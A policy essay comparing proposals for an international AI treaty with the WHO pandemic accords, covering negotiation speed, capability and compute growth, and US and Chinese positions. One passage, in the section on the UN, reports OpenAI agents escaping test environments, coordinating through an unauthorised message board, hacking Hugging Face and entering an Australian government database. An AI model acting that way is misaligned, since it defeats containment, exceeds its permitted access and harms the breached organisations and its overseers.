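A test of this kind would need an agreement to make it binding. Governments could start with a framework convention before they have settled the details. States first join a treaty that sets aims and institutions, and later negotiate protocols with more demanding duties.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, proposes a framework convention for AI. It was published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the plan sets limits by level of risk instead of by amount of computing power. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk. Nobody could develop a model above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control methods existed. These levels would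 match the danger more closely than a limit on computing power, but someone would have to decide which level a new model had reached, and its developer would have a strong incentive to argue for a lower one.

WHO has used the framework method for tobacco. The tobacco convention was already in force when its parties negotiated a protocol on illicit trade, which they adopted in 2012. But the best-known framework treaties are those on ozone and climate, so a framework convention on AI would not necessarily draw on WHO's example.

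The Pandemic Agreement follows the framework convention method only in part, because states cannot join before the PABS annex is ready. A true framework convention on AI would avoid that obstacle, because a government could join the main treaty without accepting any protocol. But the countries with the leading AI companies could then join the convention and take part in its meetings while staying out of the protocol that limited those companies. The link between the Agreement and its annex was meant to prevent such selective membership. Drafters of an AI convention would have to decide which duties every member must accept.

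### A standing agency

*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, both worked on the UN's advisory body on AI. They published the article on 6 July 2026, while the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was meeting in Geneva.

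The agency would maintain a shared body of evidence and support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents. It would help governments learn to regulate AI and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. WHO does similar work for health, but Chesterman and Hall do not mention it. They do not list declaring emergencies among the agency's tasks, and they say it would neither license every model nor act as a world government for AI. Chesterman had earlier proposed an agency of the same name, modeled on the IAEA.

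They also suggest that a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies could begin the work without waiting for a treaty with universal membership, building on the existing network of national AI institutes. This would be much quicker than founding a body like the WHO, but the coalition would start without an opt-out rule, and countries outside it would have no duty to report anything.

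Chesterman and Hall name four problems that call for an agency: the speed of AI, the differences between national rules, the weak accountability of companies and the unequal distribution of benefits. Their design looks better suited to some of these problems than to others. Common standards would reduce the differences between national rules, and technical help would make regulation possible in poorer countries. But they say companies resist outside scrutiny and meaningful constraints, and an agency that relied on voluntary cooperation could not impose either. National regulators would have to do that, perhaps using the agency's evidence.

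The World Internet Conference group wants a stronger body within the UN, separate from the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has proposed. The body would start from the UN's existing digital technology office, with a mandate from the General Assembly. It would set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority", and members would gradually take on binding duties through conventions. Most of its authority would depend on these conventions, which governments have yet to write. The group's models for the body include the emergency arrangements of the IHR, the only part taken from WHO, as well as climate assessments, aviation standards and peer review of nuclear safety.

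### What arms-control designs do differently

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies extreme risks from AI, published a draft treaty in 2025 called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop development before anyone built a system far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well below what today's frontier models use. Members would also track AI chips, check how people used them, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

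MIRI's draft treaty draws on arms control because MIRI expects the parties to distrust each other. Each government may fear that if it stops, its rival will carry on and win. A promise to report dangerous work would not remove that fear, so the draft centres on limits and verification.

The table sets out the problem that each of the main models addresses, with some of the AI proposals that use it.

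| Model | Problem it addresses | Use for AI | What it does not solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health emergencies | Others need a quick warning of a danger that has already appeared | Truby's emergency plan; the criteria of Gomez and colleagues | It does not stop anyone from building a dangerous model |
| Climate science | Governments lack a shared account of the evidence | The shared evidence proposed by Chesterman and Hall | Agreement on the evidence creates no duties |
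| Aviation and shipping | Products cross borders, so countries need compatible safety standards | Trager and colleagues' certification of countries | Experts must know how to make the product safe |
| Arms control | Each state fears that a rival will gain from its restraint | MIRI's draft treaty | It says less about responding to accidents |

Under a system based on the IHR, other governments would learn that the model had been stolen and could warn the operators of power grids, banks and hospitals, but the system would not have prevented the model from being built. MIRI's draft would stop companies from training more powerful models, so thieves would have less to steal in future. Its tracking of chips might also make it harder to run a stolen model on a large scale. But the draft would not remove existing models, so governments would still need a way to warn each other.

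An AI treaty could include both inspections and accident notification, as nuclear law does. The IAEA inspects nuclear material to check that governments are not diverting it to weapons, while a separate convention requires states to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Governments adopted that convention in 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster, without having to give up any reactors.

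## Could a treaty made at this pace keep up with AI?

If an AI treaty took as long as the Pandemic Agreement, AI would change greatly during the negotiations. The World Health Assembly opened the pandemic talks on 1 December 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. When it adopted the Agreement in May 2025, the best AI models could do programming jobs that take a skilled person two hours. Eighteen months later, with the PABS annex still unfinished, the best models could do jobs that take about a working week. How much this matters depends on what an AI treaty would regulate, because some duties go out of date much faster than others.

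### What AI could do at each stage of the talks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a measure that covers the whole period. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this time measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it.

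The table sets these horizons beside the pandemic talks. Most of the figures are estimates that METR (2026) revised in January. The two earliest come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's older data. The latest comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's November update.

| Date | Stage of the pandemic talks | A leading AI model of the time | Time horizon |
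|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | The Assembly opens the treaty talks | davinci-002 | 9 seconds |
| May 2022 | The Assembly opens the IHR talks | GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds |
| Mid-2023 | Negotiators start to soften the duties on prevention | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| May–June 2024 | The treaty talks miss their deadline; the Assembly adopts the IHR amendments | GPT-4o | 5 to 6 minutes |
| May 2025 | The Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement | o3 | 2 hours |
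| September 2025 | The IHR amendments take effect | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours |
| May 2026 | The annex talks miss their deadline | Claude Mythos Preview | Around or above 16 hours, where METR's tests became unreliable |
| November 2026 | The annex talks continue | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The horizon grew roughly 800-fold between the start of the treaty talks and the Agreement's adoption, though the exact figure means little because METR tested the earliest models on an older set of tasks. Growth also sped up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models released since 2023, METR's revised estimate of the doubling time was 131 days, and Faisal gives 3.6 months as the latest figure.

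These numbers may be an uneven measure of AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of the rise between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 was within this easier 2-to-30-minute range.

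METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. For the November update, METR added tasks that need more judgment, and the models did worse. For example, the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure as they grow.

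Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found.

If the 33-fold gap stays constant, it would give treaty negotiators about 18 months, or five doublings at the latest rate, but the Pandemic Agreement took 42 months to adopt. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, and if he is right, governments have longer. Real capabilities would still change a good deal during talks as long as those for the Pandemic Agreement.

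### How much AI grows during a negotiation

The same comparison is possible for the chips that AI runs on. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, a note published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimate how much computing power chip makers sell each quarter. Since 2024 that amount has doubled about every nine months. If the trend continues, growth over T months is:

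growth = 2^(T/9)

A doubling every nine months gives 2.5-fold growth in a year. Growth would be a little over 6-fold during talks as long as those on the IHR amendments, which took about 24 months from the Assembly's mandate to adoption, and about 25-fold over the 42 months the Pandemic Agreement took.

Other measures of computing power show faster growth. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson finds that all available capacity, not only each quarter's new chips, has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

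| Length of talks | New chips sold each quarter | Total capacity | Largest training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold | 5-fold |
| 24 months (IHR amendments, to adoption) | 6-fold | 11-fold | 25-fold |
| 42 months (Pandemic Agreement, to adoption) | 25-fold | 65-fold | 280-fold |
| 66 months (Pandemic Agreement, to the annex deadline of May 2027) | 160-fold | 710-fold | 7,000-fold |

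These figures extrapolate past trends and are not forecasts, and the bottom row extrapolates especially far. Chip sales grew about 6-fold in 2023 before slowing to the present rate. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, though it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

These figures also measure inputs, not danger. Companies use many of the new chips to serve more customers with existing models, which may add little risk. But risk can grow without more chips, because better methods get more out of the same hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. AI may also be speeding up its own development. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from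 November suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, projections based on past trends could be too low.

A compute threshold written into a treaty could soon become outdated. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ training operations. Thirteen months later, xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about fifty times as many. Developers may exceed the EU's threshold, which only brings a model under extra rules, but a threshold that once covered a handful of exceptional models soon covers many ordinary ones. At 5-fold growth a year, the largest training runs would exceed even a threshold set at ten times the current maximum in about 17 months.

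### How long other treaties took

The Pandemic Agreement's pace falls between those of the slowest and fastest treaties of its kind. The table measures time from the first formal mandate to negotiate or draft a text.

| Instrument | First mandate | Adoption | Months | Entry into force | Further months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl notification convention | May 1986 | September 1986 | 4 | October 1986 | 1 |
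| 2024 IHR amendments | May 2022 | June 2024 | 24 | September 2025 | 16 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | January 2022 | May 2024 | 28 | Requires five ratifications | – |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | March 1985 | September 1987 | 30 | January 1989 | 16 |
| Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | May 2025 | 42 | Requires the annex and sixty ratifications | – |
| Tobacco convention | May 1996 | May 2003 | 84 | February 2005 | 21 |
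| 2005 IHR revision | May 1995 | May 2005 | 120 | June 2007 | 25 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The Assembly set up the negotiating body for the tobacco convention only in May 1999, and counting from then cuts the convention's 84 months to 48. A Council of Europe committee was studying the case for an AI treaty from September 2019, and counting from then would double that treaty's 28 months. Seven instruments are too few to prove what makes a treaty fast, but the quick ones have some things in common.

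The Chernobyl convention was negotiated under very favorable conditions. It dealt with one narrow subject and imposed only a light duty on states. The IAEA already existed, and the experts who met in the summer of 1986 could build on guidelines it had published in 1985 on exchanging information about such accidents. Only three states had to accept the convention for it to enter into force.

The Montreal Protocol was negotiated quickly even though it required states to cut their use of chemicals that their industries sold. Its negotiators had a 1985 framework convention to build on and a short list of substances to control. Few companies made those substances, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits and hoped to sell the replacements. AI chips and frontier models also come from a small number of companies. But a company that gives up a more powerful model has no safe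 substitute to sell, which makes a limit on AI harder to accept.

All four of the fastest instruments built on earlier texts or preparatory work. That doesn't guarantee speed, because the 2005 revision of the IHR also started from an existing text and took a decade. It replaced a list of three diseases with a duty that covers any dangerous outbreak, a much bigger change than most of the 2024 amendments.

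Disasters don't reliably speed up treaty negotiations either. Chernobyl led to a convention within five months, and SARS probably pushed governments to finish the IHR revision, but COVID-19 led to 42 months of talks and an incomplete treaty. The warning of future accidents that governments wanted after Chernobyl was easier to promise than the vaccines and technology that poorer countries wanted after COVID-19.

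This suggests that an AI treaty covering only accident reporting could be quick, perhaps taking months if a draft were ready. A treaty limiting what companies may build would, at best, move at a pace closer to the Montreal Protocol's, and chip sales would grow roughly 10-fold during 30 months of talks.

### Writing duties that last

The simplest remedy for slow updating is to write duties that rarely need updating. The 2005 IHR applied to COVID-19 from the first cases, although the virus was new, because they are not limited to listed diseases. An AI treaty could require governments to report any serious incident that might affect other countries, whatever kind of model was involved.

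The Council of Europe's convention takes this approach to AI. Its drafting committee began work before ChatGPT existed, yet the text did not become obsolete when ChatGPT appeared, because it consists largely of general duties. However, general wording lets each government decide what a duty requires, and it cannot specify when a company must stop training a model. For that, a treaty needs a definition or a number, and someone has to keep it current.

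### Changing the technical rules without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol has a well-tested way to tighten its rules without new ratification. Its parties can tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list, by a qualified majority vote if they can't reach consensus. The change binds every party about six months after the official notice. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each state must ratify. The original text called for halving the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s, and in 1990 the parties used the faster procedure to require a complete phase-out by 2000.

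The Pandemic Agreement's opt-out rule for later technical annexes is weaker because any party can refuse a change. An AI treaty could put its computing threshold, list of dangerous capabilities and testing methods in an annex and change them by either procedure.

How quickly a treaty can be updated depends on who must agree to a change, as well as on where the rule is written. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security agreements and concluded that such agreements have to adapt to new technology, as the Biological Weapons Convention has had to do with synthetic biology. Another of the five, the Wassenaar Arrangement, coordinates controls on arms exports. Its members meet every year but decide by consensus, and Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists. Updates to an AI annex could be blocked in the same way if they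 needed everyone's agreement, even if the treaty's members met every month.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes several plans for reviewing a computing threshold. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want the members of their proposed treaty to meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think a threshold may need revising every couple of months. Diplomats could hardly negotiate that often, so such a schedule would in effect give the job to experts. Domestic laws already delegate such updates. The EU's AI Act leaves them to officials, as did a 2023 American executive order that has since been revoked.

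States have been unwilling to give an international body this kind of power over health, and a threshold for AI would be more sensitive. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, a limit on computing power has to come down to stay as strict. At every review, the countries with leading AI companies would therefore be asked to accept a lower limit.

The treaty should also specify what happens to a limit if members meet to review it and fail to agree. If the old limit stays, any country that benefits from a weak limit has a reason to stall. The treaty could instead lower the limit by a set amount each year unless members vote to keep it, so a country that wants a weaker limit would have to win the vote. The automatic cut might turn out stricter or looser than the evidence supports, but the limit would at least keep changing when members disagree. It would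 be hard to get the countries that benefit from weak limits to accept such a rule at the start.

### Applying the treaty before ratification

Governments can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally while their parliaments consider it. The Chernobyl convention lets a state do this from the day it signs. The best-known case is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. Provisional application is less secure than ratification because a state can normally end it by giving notice, and some constitutions restrict it.

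Provisional application could save an AI treaty a year or two. The 2024 IHR amendments took 16 months to go from adoption to legal effect, long enough for chip sales to more than triple. But provisional application would not have shortened the 42 months that governments spent negotiating the Pandemic Agreement, and it could not bring the Agreement into use now, because the annex that states would have to apply does not exist. Technical annexes and expert bodies also save time only after governments have agreed on the main terms.

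### Starting with fewer countries

Having fewer negotiators is one of the few remedies that could shorten the bargaining itself. AI suits this approach better than disease does. A pathogen can emerge anywhere, so a pandemic treaty needs nearly every country to join. But according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An agreement between those two governments could in principle cover more than four-fifths of that computing power.

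Small groups have their own problems. The United States and Russia negotiated START II, a nuclear arms treaty, by themselves, and it never entered into force, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Two rivals may distrust each other more than 190 countries do on average, and if either refuses to join, there is no treaty. Countries outside the group would have no say in rules that affect them, and a developer could move its work to one of those countries to avoid the rules. The group could let others join later on the same terms, perhaps by offering them access to chips or AI services, but the first members would have written those terms to suit themselves.

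### When postponing the detail postpones the treaty

Many of these remedies postpone some decisions, and the PABS annex shows how that can go wrong. Postponing the annex looked reasonable in April 2025. Habibi and Phelan suggested that year that the earlier talks might help governments agree on it, since the main text already settled several of the hardest points, including the 20% share of production.

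The postponement has instead added at least two years, enough for another 6-fold growth on the trend in chip sales. After the November 2026 round of annex talks, the co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes of Brazil, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). But Buder had written in July that people close to the talks thought an early finish unlikely, and the Assembly's deadline is still six months away.

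The annex contains the central bargain, so no state can sign the treaty until the annex is finished. Governments also left the Montreal Protocol for later, but states could sign and ratify the 1985 ozone convention without it.

An AI treaty that set a limit in principle but left the number to an annex would repeat the mistake. The number determines which companies have to stop and which can continue, so it is the central bargain. Governments could safely postpone technical details such as the format of incident reports or the methods for counting chips. If they postponed the number, they would have to either let states join without it, and get a treaty that restrains nobody, or make everyone wait, as WHO's members are doing now.

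### Are slow talks a reason to start sooner?

Supporters of an AI treaty can argue that because talks take years, governments should begin them now. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) makes this argument from the climate negotiations, which took 21 annual conferences to produce the Paris Agreement. It proposes that governments outline frameworks and even draft text while experts still disagree about the risks, so that an agreement is ready if severe risks become concrete.

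The arithmetic partly supports his argument. If talks take a fixed time, each year of delay in starting them means that chip sales grow another 2.5-fold before the treaty is ready. Waiting for proof of danger could also mean acting only after the disaster that the treaty is meant to prevent.

His own example is less encouraging about starting early. As he notes, the climate conferences began in 1995, before scientists had reached a strong consensus, and produced the Kyoto Protocol within two years. The United States never ratified it, many countries fell short of their targets, and emissions kept rising. Starting early gave governments a forum and a text to negotiate, but did not make them more willing to give up coal and oil.

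Drafting a treaty early can also lock in the wrong provisions. Anyone writing a detailed AI treaty in December 2021 would have had little reason to cover agents that work for days without help. Ramakrishnan reports that in September 2026 some delegations in the annex talks saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. That is reasonable for countries whose bargaining power depends on the wording, and pathogens do not become many times more capable during negotiations. But the longer negotiators take to perfect an AI treaty, the more of it may be out of date when they finish.

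Health Policy Watch reports that Anne-Claire Amprou, now back in the annex talks, defends an imperfect text because governments can build on it later. For AI, this works only if governments can add to the treaty much faster than they made it, so the procedure for changing the rules may deserve more of the negotiators' time than the first set of numbers.

The Chernobyl convention is probably the best evidence for starting now. Its drafters could finish in a few months partly because the IAEA had done much of the technical work before the accident, when hardly anyone was asking for a treaty. Governments could likewise prepare an AI notification convention, with agreed definitions, a reporting form and a list of contact points, and keep it ready until enough of them want it. A draft limit on frontier models would also be useful, if only because negotiators would not have to learn the subject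 from scratch, but they would still have to persuade the countries with the most powerful models to accept it.

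## Would the states that matter most join?

The United States, which holds most of the world's AI computing power, has refused to take part in either pandemic accord, and its president has rejected international control of AI. China calls for global rules and has founded an organisation to work on them, but the United States is not a member. A treaty limiting frontier AI would need both countries, whereas the pandemic accords can function without one of them, though less well.

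### How the United States left

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14155, *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025). He complained that WHO had mishandled COVID-19, had failed to make urgent reforms and could not show that it was free of political influence from its members. He also objected that China pays WHO nearly 90% less than the United States does, despite having a far larger population. He ordered the Secretary of State to stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement and the International Health Regulations amendments, and declared that neither would bind the United States.

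The declaration was not enough to keep the amendments from binding the United States, which is a party to the IHR whether or not it belongs to WHO. Under the opt-out rule, the amendments would have bound it if it had stayed silent. The government sent its formal rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. The letter contained no reasons, but health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave several in a joint statement that HHS, the US health department, published the same day. They said the amendments expanded WHO's role in emergencies, interfered with the national right to make health policy, used vague terms such as "solidarity", and could stifle scientific debate. They also said the amendments did too little about China's influence over WHO.

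The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. In a second joint statement from HHS, Rubio and Kennedy announced that all American funding and staffing of WHO's work had ended. They said that WHO had not approved the withdrawal and claimed that the United States owed it compensation. The country would now protect itself, they said, through "direct, bilateral, and results-driven partnerships". The older version of the IHR still binds the United States, so it must still report dangerous outbreaks to WHO.

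American policy has reversed several times. Trump first gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO in July 2020, and Joe Biden cancelled it on his first day in office in January 2021. The IHR amendments that Trump's government rejected had begun as a proposal from Biden's. Other governments would have to consider this history before limiting their AI companies in exchange for an American promise.

### The sovereignty campaigns

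The US campaign against the accords began well before Trump's return. Since 2022, Senator Ron Johnson has promoted a bill that would require Senate approval for any WHO pandemic treaty, and the House passed it in 2024. Johnson warned that WHO could declare emergencies inside member states and that the response might include school closures and vaccine mandates. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) includes his comments and a congressman's attack on "unelected globalists".

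In Europe, the most visible opponent was Robert Fico, the Slovak prime minister who forced the committee vote on the Pandemic Agreement. Besides objecting on sovereignty, he said the Agreement interfered with human rights and had annexes "about which nothing is known", the Slovak news agency TASR reported in *Premier* (2025). Poland, Israel, Italy, Russia and Iran were among the states that abstained with Slovakia, The Irish Times reported in *More than 120 countries back treaty to share vaccines in pandemics* (2025). In a video shown to delegates, Kennedy called WHO "moribund" and urged other countries to treat the American withdrawal as a wake-up call, but the delegates received it in silence.

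Slovakia did not press its objection when the full Assembly met the next day. Marek Krajčí, a Slovak member of parliament, accused Fico of hypocrisy for this, according to TASR's *Krajci*.

The table compares the campaigns' main claims with the adopted texts. The wording of the amendments comes from WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

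| Claim | What the text provides | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| The amendments let WHO "order global lockdowns" and travel restrictions (HHS) | WHO's recommendations are "non-binding advice" | No |
| The amendments compel countries to adopt digital health documents (Kennedy and Rubio) | Documents may be digital or non-digital, subject to any other treaty a state has joined | No |
| WHO could declare emergencies that lead to closures and vaccine mandates (Johnson) | WHO can declare an emergency over a government's objection, but the government decides how to respond | Only about the declaration |
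| The amendments could stifle scientific debate (Kennedy and Rubio) | Countries must build a capacity to deal with misinformation | Possibly, if a government uses this as a reason to censor |
| Governments adopted the amendments in a rush (HHS) | Talks took two years, but delegates were still writing the final text in the last week | Partly |
| The Agreement violates sovereignty and human rights (Fico) | Parties keep the right to make their own laws, and respect for human rights is a guiding principle | No |
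| The Agreement has unknown annexes (Fico) | The PABS annex was unwritten, but no state can sign before it is finished | Yes in May 2025, though no state has to join without reading it |

WHO could not give governments orders, despite claims that it could. Opponents' worry about its influence is more reasonable, because a government that wants to close schools can point to WHO's advice, and a government that wants to keep them open may have to explain itself to voters. But a government can already face that pressure from its own scientists. A state with a narrower objection could join the Agreement with a reservation, which Article 25 allows unless it conflicts with the treaty's purpose ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

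Some critics wanted WHO to be stronger, at least toward China. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, welcomed the treaty negotiators' failure to meet their 2024 deadline. It argued that the main lesson of COVID-19 was the need for faster warnings and sharing of genetic data, and that China had hidden information it had already promised to share. That is a fair criticism of the IHR, and the amendments did little to address it. But to get information from a government that withholds it, WHO would need a right to investigate without consent, and that right would also apply in the United States. American negotiators on an AI treaty would face the same choice, because they would surely want inspectors in Chinese data centers and China would ask for the same access to American ones.

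The sovereignty objection would be much harder to dismiss for a treaty limiting AI than it was for the accords. Defenders of the accords could answer the claim about lockdowns by quoting the text, but an AI treaty really would stop American companies from doing things that American law now allows. Its supporters would have to argue that the limit is worth accepting because it also binds rivals. The Senate has accepted that argument before, in nuclear arms treaties with Moscow, so the objection need not defeat the treaty.

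### China's organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, but the United States did not. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists the other signatories besides China as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, and ten African and twelve Asian countries.

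The organisation's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that Chinese President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the needs of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies."

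The founders went from proposal to signature in a year, far less time than the Pandemic Agreement has taken. They moved quickly because they did not have to persuade reluctant states. But without those states, the organisation has little power over frontier AI, since most of the leading companies are in a country that is not a member. It could still set standards that its members' regulators use, and it gives China a place to build support among countries that feel left out of the American AI industry.

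It is hard to tell from this how China would respond to a treaty that limited its own developers, because China risks little by calling for global governance while the United States refuses to discuss it.

### The United Nations and the American refusal

The UN's own bodies have wider membership but less legal force. The General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue lets governments exchange views, but neither can impose a duty.

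Interest has grown quickly. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Delegates had recent incidents to discuss. The scientific panel had just described how a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. Australia's prime minister then disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

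Trump said in his speech on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI and would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told a UN meeting a year earlier that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

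The day after Trump's speech, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, invited the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what each of them asked for:

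- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing new threats. He said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe.
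- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments, common safety tests, and notification of serious incidents.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share the full records of what their agents did, and wanted more use of open-source AI so that a few companies or countries do not hold all the power.

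All four wanted better incident reporting or disclosure, the part of the IHR that transfers most easily to AI. But the American government did not accept even these proposals as a basis for wider rules. Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

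The American position still allows some agreements. The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among the developments of that week. Trump's government has also replaced its health work through WHO with bilateral agreements. For AI, this may mean that the government will exchange information with a rival when it controls the terms, but will not give authority to an international body. That would permit a notification agreement between a few powers but probably rule out an agency with inspectors, at least under this president.

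### Guterres's deadline and the American calendar

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. He wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had also sought support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

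If most of the drafting were done beforehand, a year would be enough to negotiate a political declaration or, as the Chernobyl convention suggests, an agreement on reporting incidents. Agreeing on a framework with strong oversight by November 2027 would be exceptionally fast, even if the United States supported it.

A new American Congress takes office in January 2027, but it can only partly change this. Congress could pass a law that required companies to report incidents or get a licence for frontier models. Such a law would make a later treaty easier to accept, because American companies would already be doing much of what the treaty required. But the president could veto the law, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Congress also cannot make a president negotiate a treaty. Even if he did, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it, so 34 senators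 could block it.

Presidents have often made international agreements without a Senate vote. Johnson's bill would prevent this for a pandemic treaty, and opponents of an AI treaty could propose a similar bill. An agreement made by a president alone is also easier for the next president to abandon. If the current trend continues, AI chip sales will have grown about 7-fold by the time Trump's term ends in January 2029.

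### How many countries does a treaty need?

The effect of an American refusal depends on what a treaty is for. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped to provide them, by whose efforts they depend on. If x₁, x₂, … xₙ stand for the efforts of n countries, the amount of the good that everyone gets, G, can take several forms:

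- weakest link: G = min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ)
- aggregate effort: G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- single best effort: G = max(x₁, x₂, … xₙ)

Barrett's standard example of a weakest-link good is the eradication of smallpox. As long as the virus was spreading in one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating. Climate protection depends on aggregate effort, since a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. One country could defend everyone against an asteroid. Barrett's two other types are mutual restraint, where countries must refrain from doing something, and coordination, where they must follow the same standard.

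The accords and a possible AI treaty contain duties of all these types. The table applies Barrett's scheme to both, with examples chosen to match.

| Type of good | In health | In AI | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Detecting an outbreak before it spreads | Keeping dangerous model weights from thieves | Every country where it could happen |
| Aggregate effort | Paying for laboratories in poor countries | Reporting incidents so that others can learn | As many as possible, but each one helps |
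| Single best effort | Inventing a vaccine | Finding a reliable way to make models safe | One capable country, if it shares the result |
| Mutual restraint | Not making biological weapons | Not training models above a limit | Every country able to do it |
| Coordination | Using one form of vaccination certificate | Using one definition of an incident | Enough countries to make the standard useful |

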